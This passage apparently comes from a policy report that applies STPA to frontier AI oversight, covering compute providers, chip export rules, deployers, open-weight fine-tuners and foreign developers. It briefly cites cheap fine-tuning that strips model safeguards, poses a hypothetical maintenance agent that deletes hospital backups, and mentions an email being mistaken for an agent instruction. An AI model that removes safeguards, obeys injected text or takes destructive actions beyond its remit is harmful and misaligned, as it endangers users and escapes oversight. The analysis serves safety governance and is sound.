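At the other extreme, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* examines one simple control loop during operation, so it can go through the controller's decisions and process model, the sensors and the delays one by one and list how AI could cause trouble in each. By its own account, it does not fully address systems with several AI agents or with no single controller. Its list can therefore help with individual loops inside frontier AI oversight but not with conflicts between authorities.

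### Different analysts, different lines

Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such qualitative methods, which let others check an analyst's judgments but don't eliminate them. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, chosen for their differences, do the same analysis and compare the hazards they find.

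The six participants in the Avola workshops started with the same map and worksheet but made different additions. Staff from civil society organizations added more places to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil court, and asked who held the contractor accountable. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the program. Ombudsman staff added little beyond counselors and support organizations, and one of them remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. Two people per group are too few to separate the influence of their jobs from that of their personalities. Still, a researcher who had consulted only the municipality would probably have drawn a map with more politicians and fewer ways to complain.

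De Troya and colleagues report that these contributions revealed hazards they could not have found from the public register alone. But the participants brought new facts as well as new actors, so these findings can't be attributed entirely to the wider boundary.

The level of detail can also change the results, even when the boundary stays the same. For the STPA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues reduced their 15 controllers to three: the coding agent, the engineer who uses it, and a safety and security team. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from these controllers' seven control actions, or about three for each. The model of the world economy has 2.5 for each, so its larger total comes from having more control actions to examine and is little indication of how thorough the analysis was.

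*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process. DeepSTPA found more hazards, causes and remedies, but it was more complex and took longer. Because DeepSTPA also models the functions of the machine-learning component in finer detail, the comparison cannot show how many of the extra findings came from including development.

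Researchers could isolate the boundary's effect by giving similar teams the same system, documents and list of losses but different boundaries, then comparing the hazards they find. They would also have to decide whether to give more time to teams with more actors to examine. The extra time might explain any extra findings, but without it those teams would have to examine each actor less closely, as analysts with a fixed budget usually must.

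## Chipmakers and cloud providers as suppliers or as controllers

Companies train and run frontier models on thousands of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia is the largest designer of these chips, and compute providers buy them and rent them out. An analyst who models a single developer can treat computing power as an input, much like electricity. But a chipmaker can refuse a sale and a compute provider can close an account, and in STPA both are control actions. Whether suppliers belong inside the boundary depends on how much authority and information they have and whether they can act in time.

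### From chip design to a running model

A supplier's first chance to act comes before the chip exists. A company that can't buy advanced chips may design its own and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce them. The foundry can examine the design, ask who ordered it, and refuse the job, though a front company may hide the real customer. Making and installing chips takes months, so even a slow refusal can come in time. Under US export rules, foundries must already presume that certain advanced chips are subject to control. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026 and left foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

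The next stage is the sale, where a seller needs a BIS license to send the most advanced chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to someone who could not have bought them. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A license application holds up the shipment until officials decide, so a delay costs the buyer money but doesn't let the chips through. A monthly report gives weaker protection, because the chips may have been running for weeks before BIS hears of them. Commerce also drafted a rule requiring US approval for chip exports anywhere in the world but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg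 Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Suppliers can also refuse sales that the law allows. The US government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, but Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped these sales, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

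Chip sellers may want to check that delivered chips stay where the buyer said they would be, and Nvidia has software for this called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

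All this is company policy, but the Chip Security Act would make location tracking or inventory monitoring a legal requirement for advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, the bill allows for inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signal could reveal that a chip had been moved as soon as it was back online, while an inspector might not notice it was missing until the next visit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests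 that at least some tracking is practical.

Tracking provides only feedback. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Nvidia could refuse to sell the owner more chips and prosecutors could bring a case, but the diverted chips would keep running in the meantime. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating license before going online, which would add a control action on the chip itself. Eastland reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

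Renting out chips was harder for BIS to control than selling them. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its rules on China. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, estimates from outside reports that renting could raise China's access to advanced AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026. BIS had in effect drawn its boundary around the chips and left out rental, which gave access to the same computing power.

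The November rule covers this route when the data center is outside the United States. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power BIS uses for chips. The National Law Review equates this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its newer B200s. The seller must also collect the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

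Data center operators that start serving such customers after the chips arrive also need a license, even if they had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

The rule is in force, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether Congress has given BIS authority for the whole rule, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to provide it. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22 in January 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

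BIS also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, although many data centers seem to have believed otherwise. In STPA terms, BIS thought it had given a command that the data centers never received. The new rule partly addresses this by requiring sellers to tell data centers that a later change of use may need a license, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

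The rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a different rule that would have required US compute providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious use, as DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes. Commerce could then have blocked or restricted some customers' use of the service, according to the law firm WSGR. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed this rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the training reports. An analyst should therefore mark both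 duties as proposed, even if many providers identify their large customers anyway to get paid.

Once a model is training or serving users, the compute provider can still suspend the account, and providers sometimes do. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its own business records without reading the customer's files, and disabled some of the unit's services about seven weeks after the report. Disabling a service takes little time, so nearly all of the delay came from establishing a reason to do it.

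### What changes when suppliers move inside

The thieves in the earlier example, who copy a frontier model and use it to attack hospitals, might run it on 700 GPUs rented under a false company name. They would have no account for the developer to close, so only the compute provider could stop the model quickly.

Leaving suppliers outside the boundary means assuming that anyone with money can get computing power. This is a sensible worst case for a developer planning its security, and it gives the developer a strong reason to prevent the theft. Once the theft has happened, nobody in the model can do anything about the rented GPUs. The analyst could record an interface assumption that compute providers know who their large customers are, but it would rest on ordinary business practice, since the federal identification rule was only a proposal.

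In this narrower model, smuggled chips are likewise a disturbance, which makes more computing power available to developers the authorities don't know about. The analyst cannot list "the seller ships chips to a front company" as an unsafe control action, because the seller isn't a controller. A training run by an unknown customer is also missing, because the model includes only known developers.

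With suppliers inside, the analyst can put the questions of STPA's third step to them:

| Control action | Missing when needed | Harmful when taken | Mistimed or wrong in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a sale | The seller ships chips to a front company for a barred buyer. | The seller turns away a legitimate medical research center because of its location. | The seller refuses only after the buyer has enough chips. |
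| Check a customer's identity | The provider rents GPUs to the thieves under a false name. | The provider collects personal records it doesn't need, and someone steals them. | The provider checks once and misses a change of owner. |
| Report a large training run | Nobody reports a run by an unknown developer. | The report reveals a customer's trade secrets. | The report arrives after the run has finished. |
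| Suspend an account | The provider leaves the thieves' account open after a warning. | The provider cuts off a hospital by mistake. | The provider restores service while the thieves still have the model. |

The third column lists new hazards, and the hospital one is especially serious. A hospital may keep its patient records on the same cloud that the thieves are using. If the provider suspends the hospital's account by mistake, it causes the loss that the suspension was meant to prevent. An operating license for every chip would carry a similar risk on a larger scale, because a fault in the licensing system could shut down data centers whose operators had done nothing wrong.

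A provider can reduce this risk by treating training differently from a service that people depend on. If it pauses a training run by mistake, the developer can usually resume from a saved copy and loses only time. Cutting off a model that hospital staff are using may cause immediate harm. A reasonable safety constraint might let the provider pause a suspicious training run at once but require it to contact a hospital before suspending the hospital's service, unless an attack is already under way.

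Surveillance is harder to limit, because the provider needs some information about its customers to control anything. Records of who rents GPUs, and for how long, could reveal a company's research plans. Reading the workload could expose patient data. A government might also demand the records for purposes unrelated to AI safety. These harms belong in the analysis only if the list of losses includes harms to the provider's customers, so an analyst who widens the boundary should review that list.

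### Where legislators have drawn the line

Lawmakers have made different choices about compute providers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The bill initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records of access. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

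Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether compute providers make good controllers.

SB 53, which followed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act put safety duties only on developers, so a control structure based on either law would leave out compute providers. The difference from SB 1047 matters most when a developer doesn't come forward. SB 1047 would have required the compute provider itself to ask what a large customer was doing. SB 53 relies on the developer to recognize that the law applies to it and to comply. This spares cloud customers some intrusive questions, but it gives compute providers no duty to notice when a developer ignores the law.

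The November export rule doesn't fill this gap, even though it places obligations on compute providers abroad. It restricts who gets computing power, chiefly to keep advanced AI from Chinese companies, and sets no safety requirements for training. An American startup could train a dangerous model in the United States without triggering the rule. An analyst should therefore identify which safety constraint BIS's control of compute enforces before counting it as oversight of training.

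### Modeling roles instead of companies

Chipmakers, compute providers and developers often overlap, although they have appeared so far as separate companies. Google designs AI chips, rents them out, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, owns a stake in Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models. A diagram with one box for Google would hide most of the relationships the analyst needs to examine.

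Suppose Google's cloud business has to decide whether to suspend Anthropic's account after a safety incident. As a compute provider, Google should act if the danger is serious. As an investor, it would lose money if the suspension hurt Anthropic, so it might act too late. As a rival developer, it might gain customers from the suspension, so it might act too readily. The analyst can look for both problems if the diagram has separate boxes for the compute provider, the investor and the developer, with a note that one company fills all three roles.

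Drawing one box per role also works when Google trains its own model on its own chips. The diagram keeps the arrow between compute provider and developer, which would disappear if each company were a single box. The analyst can then ask whether the people who run the data centers could halt a training run that their chief executive wanted. SB 1047's duties for cluster operators applied only when a "customer" used the cluster, so for a run like this one the bill relied on its separate duties for developers.

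A single role can also be spread across several companies. One firm may own a data center, another the chips in it, and a third may resell access to customers unknown to the other two. WilmerHale explains that the November rule deals with this by applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. An analyst can follow the same principle by identifying who can cut off the power, block the network connection or delete the account before assigning companies to roles.

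Roles don't identify anyone to contact, so before using the model to assign duties, the analyst has to add the names back and check that each company has given someone the job.

### How much a supplier needs to see

Cloud companies object that they know too little about their customers' work to control its safety. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposed identification rule ignored "market realities on customer information access". Its members had an interest in avoiding the cost, but providers do lack this information. A provider that rents out bare hardware can see how many chips a customer uses, how long they run and how much data moves between them. It generally can't see what a model is learning, so a company training a model to design medicines might look identical to one training a model to design poisons. If the customer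 buys through a reseller, the provider may not even know the customer's name.

Compute providers lack the feedback to enforce a constraint that no customer may train a dangerous model, which is a good reason not to assign it to them. But they do have the feedback to enforce a cruder constraint, such as a limit on how many chips an unidentified customer may use. Crude limits can matter because training a frontier model takes so much computing power.

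The November rule's threshold shows how much. BIS's unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, a common choice in training, the threshold therefore comes to 750,000 trillion operations per second. Suppose the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed. The time needed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model, would be:

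10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

A developer with 100,000 H100s could do the same work in about 29 days, so a compute provider that keeps a customer below the threshold can make a very large training run impractical without knowing anything about its content. If the provider reports only once a month, a 29-day run could finish before the report arrives, so the limit has to apply when the customer rents the chips.

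The limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations, and it has much less effect on a model that already exists. A server with eight H100s can hold some large models, so a customer could run 94 copies on 94 rented servers without crossing the threshold. The customer could also rent more servers from unrelated data centers, because the copies don't need to communicate. Splitting a training run across data centers is harder because its chips must constantly exchange results. The November rule also counts data centers together when they share work over a network.

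Compute providers therefore belong inside the boundary as controllers of large training runs, because they can learn much of what they need to know from the number of chips in use. They can't detect the danger of a stolen model running on a few hundred GPUs that way. They can still suspend the account, but only if someone else, perhaps the developer or a hospital under attack, tells them which one.

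## Companies that build on a model and people who alter open weights

When a developer keeps a model on servers it runs, every request passes through its software, so it can see much more of its customers' work than a compute provider can. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned parameters that determine the model's behavior), other people can run the model on their own machines, and their requests never reach the developer. A developer's control over deployers and fine-tuners therefore depends largely on how it provides the model.

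### Two ways to hand over a model

Suppose the hospital contractor needs a model for its maintenance agent, and the developer doesn't yet know that its model sometimes deletes backups to free disk space.

To use the model through an interface, usually called an API, the contractor opens an account and gets a key, a secret code that its software sends with each request. The agent describes the state of the network, the model on the developer's servers returns a command, and the contractor's software carries it out. The developer can screen and log both the request and the reply. But some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no logs. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), programmers liked the coding tool Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements. Without logs, a developer may still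 block a dangerous command as it passes, but it can't search last month's traffic for similar ones.

Once the developer discovers the flaw, it can block the command, retrain the model or substitute another, and every customer gets the change at once. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI is shutting down its GPT-5 and o3 models in the API on December 11, 2026, and versions that customers have fine-tuned from them will stop working the same day. This is a routine retirement with six months' notice, but it shows that a developer can disable even the versions its customers have altered.

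With open weights, the contractor downloads the weights and runs the model on a hospital server. The developer may see a download count, but it doesn't learn what the agent can access or that the agent has deleted a backup. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but a contractor that misses the warning keeps running the old version. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends open models because a model on one's own server "never gets retired". The hospital may want that too, since no model supplier can then cut off its software by mistake.

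By the graded test of control, the developer has little authority over downloaded copies, gets almost no feedback about them and has no reliable way to act in time. Deciding whether to publish the weights is its last strong control action.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. The customer sends training examples, and the developer does the training and keeps the weights. Fine-tuning this way can still undo a model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. But the developer can screen the examples, test the altered model and delete it, which it can't do when the model is on someone else's computer.

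### OpenAI's attempt to leave Cursor

A dispute in 2026 shows how much control an interface gives a developer over a large deployer. Cursor is a code editor that offers programmers models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models and proposed a cutoff date of November 12.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated those terms. xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI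 chose the longest notice the contract allowed and said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

The cutoff did not happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12 without setting a new deadline. On December 2, OpenAI announced an agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement strengthens the protections on how customers may use the models and their output. The companies have not published these protections, so outsiders can't judge whether the threat of a cutoff led to real safeguards or both companies simply had commercial reasons to settle.

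An analyst should treat cancelling a contract and suspending an account in an emergency as separate control actions. Cancelling the contract would have taken 76 days from notice to cutoff, which is far too slow for the hospital example, where the network fails after six hours. An emergency suspension can be much faster, but the Cursor dispute doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could carry one out.

The cutoff would also have been incomplete, because programmers could still have gotten OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI by entering their own OpenAI keys in Cursor or installing OpenAI's coding extension. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that the keys would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents.

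Cursor could also have replaced OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic, and Engadget quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A developer that cuts off a deployer can protect its own model from misuse, but if the deployer's product is itself dangerous, a competitor's model may keep it running. An analyst who includes only one developer in the system would overestimate what the cutoff can achieve.

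### Hazards that appear when deployers are inside

If the contractor is inside the boundary, the analyst can examine how it connects the model to other software. The developer may have tested the model with a web browser and a file editor, but the contractor adds the hospital's email, its backup system and a program that restarts servers. Even if each tool is safe alone, email and the restart program together could let an outsider shut down a server by sending a message that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Ten tools allow 1,023 combinations, so the developer can't test them all, but the contractor knows which one it will use. Connecting a tool before anyone has tested the model with the resulting set of tools is therefore an unsafe control action for the contractor.

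Other hazards appear when several companies build on one another. Suppose the contractor buys from a software company, rather than directly from the developer, and the software company's platform for building agents runs on the developer's model. The developer switches off its filter for destructive commands because the software company has promised to use its own. The software company makes that filter optional because some customers need to delete files. The contractor assumes the filter is on. No filter is running, although nobody has broken a promise. If the boundary contains only the developer, the analyst might record "customers filter destructive commands" as an interface assumption, and no other part of the model would show that it is false. If the boundary contains all three companies, the analyst can write a safety constraint that names the company that must filter and requires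 the contractor to confirm the filter is on by sending a harmless test command.

Reports of trouble may also fail to reach the developer. When the agent deletes a backup, an engineer at the contractor restores it and closes the case. The contractor has little reason to publicize the mistake and may have no contact at the developer, so the twenty other contractors using the same model may never hear about it.

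EU law covers part of this route. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must tell the companies that build on it what the model is for and how to integrate it. If the model poses systemic risk, which generally means it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. However, the provider can track only the incidents it learns about, and the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the system's provider, which may be the software company and not the model's developer. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

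The deployer need not bear every duty. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists application deployers separately from model developers and suggests considering who can avoid a harm at the least cost. For an untested set of tools, that is probably the contractor. For a flaw in the model itself, that is the developer, who can correct it for all customers at once.

### Three ways to model a fine-tuner

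Fine-tuners are harder to place because many have no contract with the developer. One company might retrain an open-weight model to write hospital discharge notes, while someone else trains the same model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks.

An analyst who treats people who alter open weights as part of the environment assumes that somebody will alter the model in the worst plausible way. The hazard is then that the developer publishes weights that others can easily make dangerous. Before publishing, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or try to make the safeguards harder to strip out. It can also have testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do. This testing matters because, as Gomes notes, the UK AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes.

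The fine-tuner can be modeled as a *controlled process*, where somebody else sets limits on the fine-tuning and checks that the fine-tuner respects them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* discusses a policy that would require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting what others can change. A developer can enforce such restrictions if the fine-tuning happens on its own servers. If the weights are open, it can write restrictions into a license but is unlikely to notice violations.

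*A controller with duties of its own.* The analyst can now ask whether the discharge-note company publishes its version without retesting the safeguards, or withdraws it too late after learning of a problem. These questions are useful for a company that wants to behave well and may have weakened the safeguards by accident, but they help little with a person who removed them on purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also warns that direct duties may be impractical and discourage innovation, because fine-tuners are numerous and varied, and more are appearing quickly.

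Treating fine-tuners as a controlled process or as controllers requires someone who can enforce the constraints. The candidates are all weak in different ways:

| Actor | What it can do | What it can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Set license terms and withhold later models | Download counts and public reports | It cannot reach copies that people already have. |
| Hosting platform | Refuse, label or remove an altered model | The files, their description and the uploader's account | The uploader can move the files to another site. |
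| Compute provider | Suspend rented machines | The number of chips and hours used | A small modification looks like ordinary work or needs no rented machines. |
| Legislature | Impose duties, liability and penalties | What investigators and courts uncover | Private modifications rarely come to light before they cause harm. |

The control structure should include platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face, because they can examine an altered model before others download it. However, in its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the platform, so hosting alone doesn't give the platform a provider's duties.

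Checking every model would also be a huge job. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 330,000 hours, or about 167 working years for one person. A platform could test models automatically and have people review the most capable and popular ones. It would still miss models shared privately, and removing a model would stop new downloads from that site but wouldn't affect existing copies.

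Lawmakers can regulate companies that sell altered models. Gomes points out that companies that deploy modified models may have to pay for the harm those models cause under the EU's revised product liability rules. This gives them a reason to test the models, but it has little influence on people with no business to protect. Lawmakers can also ban particular products. Mayer Brown describes the EU's new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which covers both those who put such systems on the market and those who deploy them for that purpose. The ban applies no matter how much computing power went into altering the model.

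### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU treats fine-tuners as controllers only if they change a model a great deal. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a person who modifies a model becomes a provider with legal duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

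The Commission has kept the option to change this approach as technology and the market develop, but its *General FAQ* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* give the same threshold. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

Take an invented open-weight model whose developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. The threshold is:

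⅓ × 3 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁵ operations

Someone then removes the model's safeguards with 10²¹ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²¹ = 10,000

The modification takes an estimated 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Eight H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could do that in under four days, but they would need about a hundred years to reach the threshold. The estimate may be too high, since the UK institute's researchers removed safeguards in minutes.

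The threshold is so high because the Commission wanted to identify people who had made something close to a new model. It reasons that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A fine-tuner usually keeps the number of parameters the same, so reaching one third of the compute means using about one third as much data as the original developer. Removing refusals takes very little data because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model.

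A fine-tuner who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the invented case, a modification of 5 × 10²⁴ would make this fine-tuner a provider, while one who knew the original compute would stay below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications count together. A company that made four modifications of 3 × 10²⁴ operations each would exceed 10²⁵ only if the Commission added them up.

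Gomes calls the treatment of small but dangerous modifications a regulatory blind spot. The guidelines leave some room to disagree, because they treat compute only as an indicator, and removing safeguards could significantly change a model's systemic risk. On that reading, someone who used 10²¹ operations might still become a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

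The European Commission also justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee how smaller ones will change it. In STPA terms, the Commission treats most fine-tuners as part of the original developer's environment and the few who cross the threshold as controllers. The arrangement works best for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights. The provider of a smaller open-weight model has no such duty, and neither does someone who removes its safeguards with a few hours of training.

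### Whether to leave fine-tuners outside

The best argument for leaving fine-tuners in the environment is that nobody commands all of them and the developer cannot undo a release. The release decision therefore has to be safe against everyone who may download the model, including people in countries whose governments won't cooperate. Their average behavior offers little reassurance. Suppose a million people download a model, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of turning it into a dangerous version and sharing it. The probability that at least one does so is:

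1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

A license that deters nine in ten fine-tuners would reduce the probability only to about 63 percent. An analyst who counts on fine-tuners' duties when approving a release is therefore relying on a weak control.

Planning for the worst fine-tuner also has drawbacks, because a developer may respond by withholding a model that would have helped many people. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, and argues that open weights are one of the few ways for the others to run and adapt advanced models themselves. He also warns that restrictions may push people toward channels that nobody monitors. Much of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use prohibited chatbots, so it suggests that withholding weights could plausibly have the same effect but doesn't demonstrate it.

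The analyst can treat fine-tuners differently before and after release. For the release decision, they belong in the environment, and the developer gets no credit for duties that a malicious fine-tuner would ignore. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer reverse the release, so if the analyst keeps everyone downstream in the environment, there are almost no controls left to examine. The discharge-note company can still retest its version, the hosting platform can remove a dangerous one, and the hospital can refuse to install a model whose safeguards nobody has checked.

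## Foreign developers inside or outside a national model

A government can inspect a developer in its own country, fine it and order it to withdraw a model. It usually has much less power over developers abroad, although their models can do just as much damage inside its borders. Which developers are foreign depends on whose oversight the analyst is modeling. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is foreign in a model of American oversight, and OpenAI is foreign in a model of Australian oversight.

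### Three ways to model a developer abroad

Suppose an American analyst wants to prevent hospital networks from failing, and a developer in China has nearly finished a model that can break into them without human help.

In an *environment model*, the Chinese developer is outside the boundary. The analyst assumes the worst plausible case, in which the developer publishes the weights without safeguards. American controllers can respond by repairing hospital software and keeping backups offline, but they can't affect the developer.

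In a *two-system model*, the developer and the Chinese authorities that supervise it belong to a separate control structure. The analyst draws whatever passes between the Chinese and American structures, such as chips, accounts, published weights and official warnings, and writes an interface assumption for each. One assumption might be that the Chinese government will warn the US government within a day if a Chinese AI agent gets into American networks. This model suits polycentric governance because the US government needs a working relationship with the Chinese government but no authority over the developer. The drawback is that an American analyst may know little about how supervision in China works in practice.

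In an *indirect-control model*, the foreign developer is a controlled process inside the American boundary. No American agency gives it orders, but the Commerce Department can forbid a chip seller to supply it, which reduces its computing power. The analyst can examine that prohibition like any other control action, for example by asking whether it comes too late.

### Command, feedback and delay

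Governments have four main means of influencing a developer abroad:

| Means | Command | Feedback | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Officials refuse a chip seller a license. | License applications, sellers' reports and intelligence | New sales stop at once, but the developer keeps the chips it has. |
| Conditions on market access | A regulator requires tests or reports from anyone selling a model in the country. | The developer's documents and incident reports | An investigation can take months. |
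| Limits on access to domestic models | A domestic developer closes foreign accounts, by choice or under orders. | Account records and traffic | Closing accounts takes hours, but their owners keep the answers they have collected. |
| Diplomacy | A government can only ask. | Whatever the other government chooses to share | An agreement takes months, but a warning could take hours once a channel works. |

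Export controls can stop working if they last long enough for foreign developers to adapt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, Commerce will lose both its control over their chip supply and the information it gets from license applications.

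Market access gives a regulator influence only over developers that want to do business in its jurisdiction. The European Commission can order an American company to withdraw a model from the EU, but the company can keep training and selling it elsewhere. A developer that releases its weights for free and earns nothing in Europe would lose little from such an order.

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can limit access to a domestic model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos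 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, so an export control directive caused the suspension.

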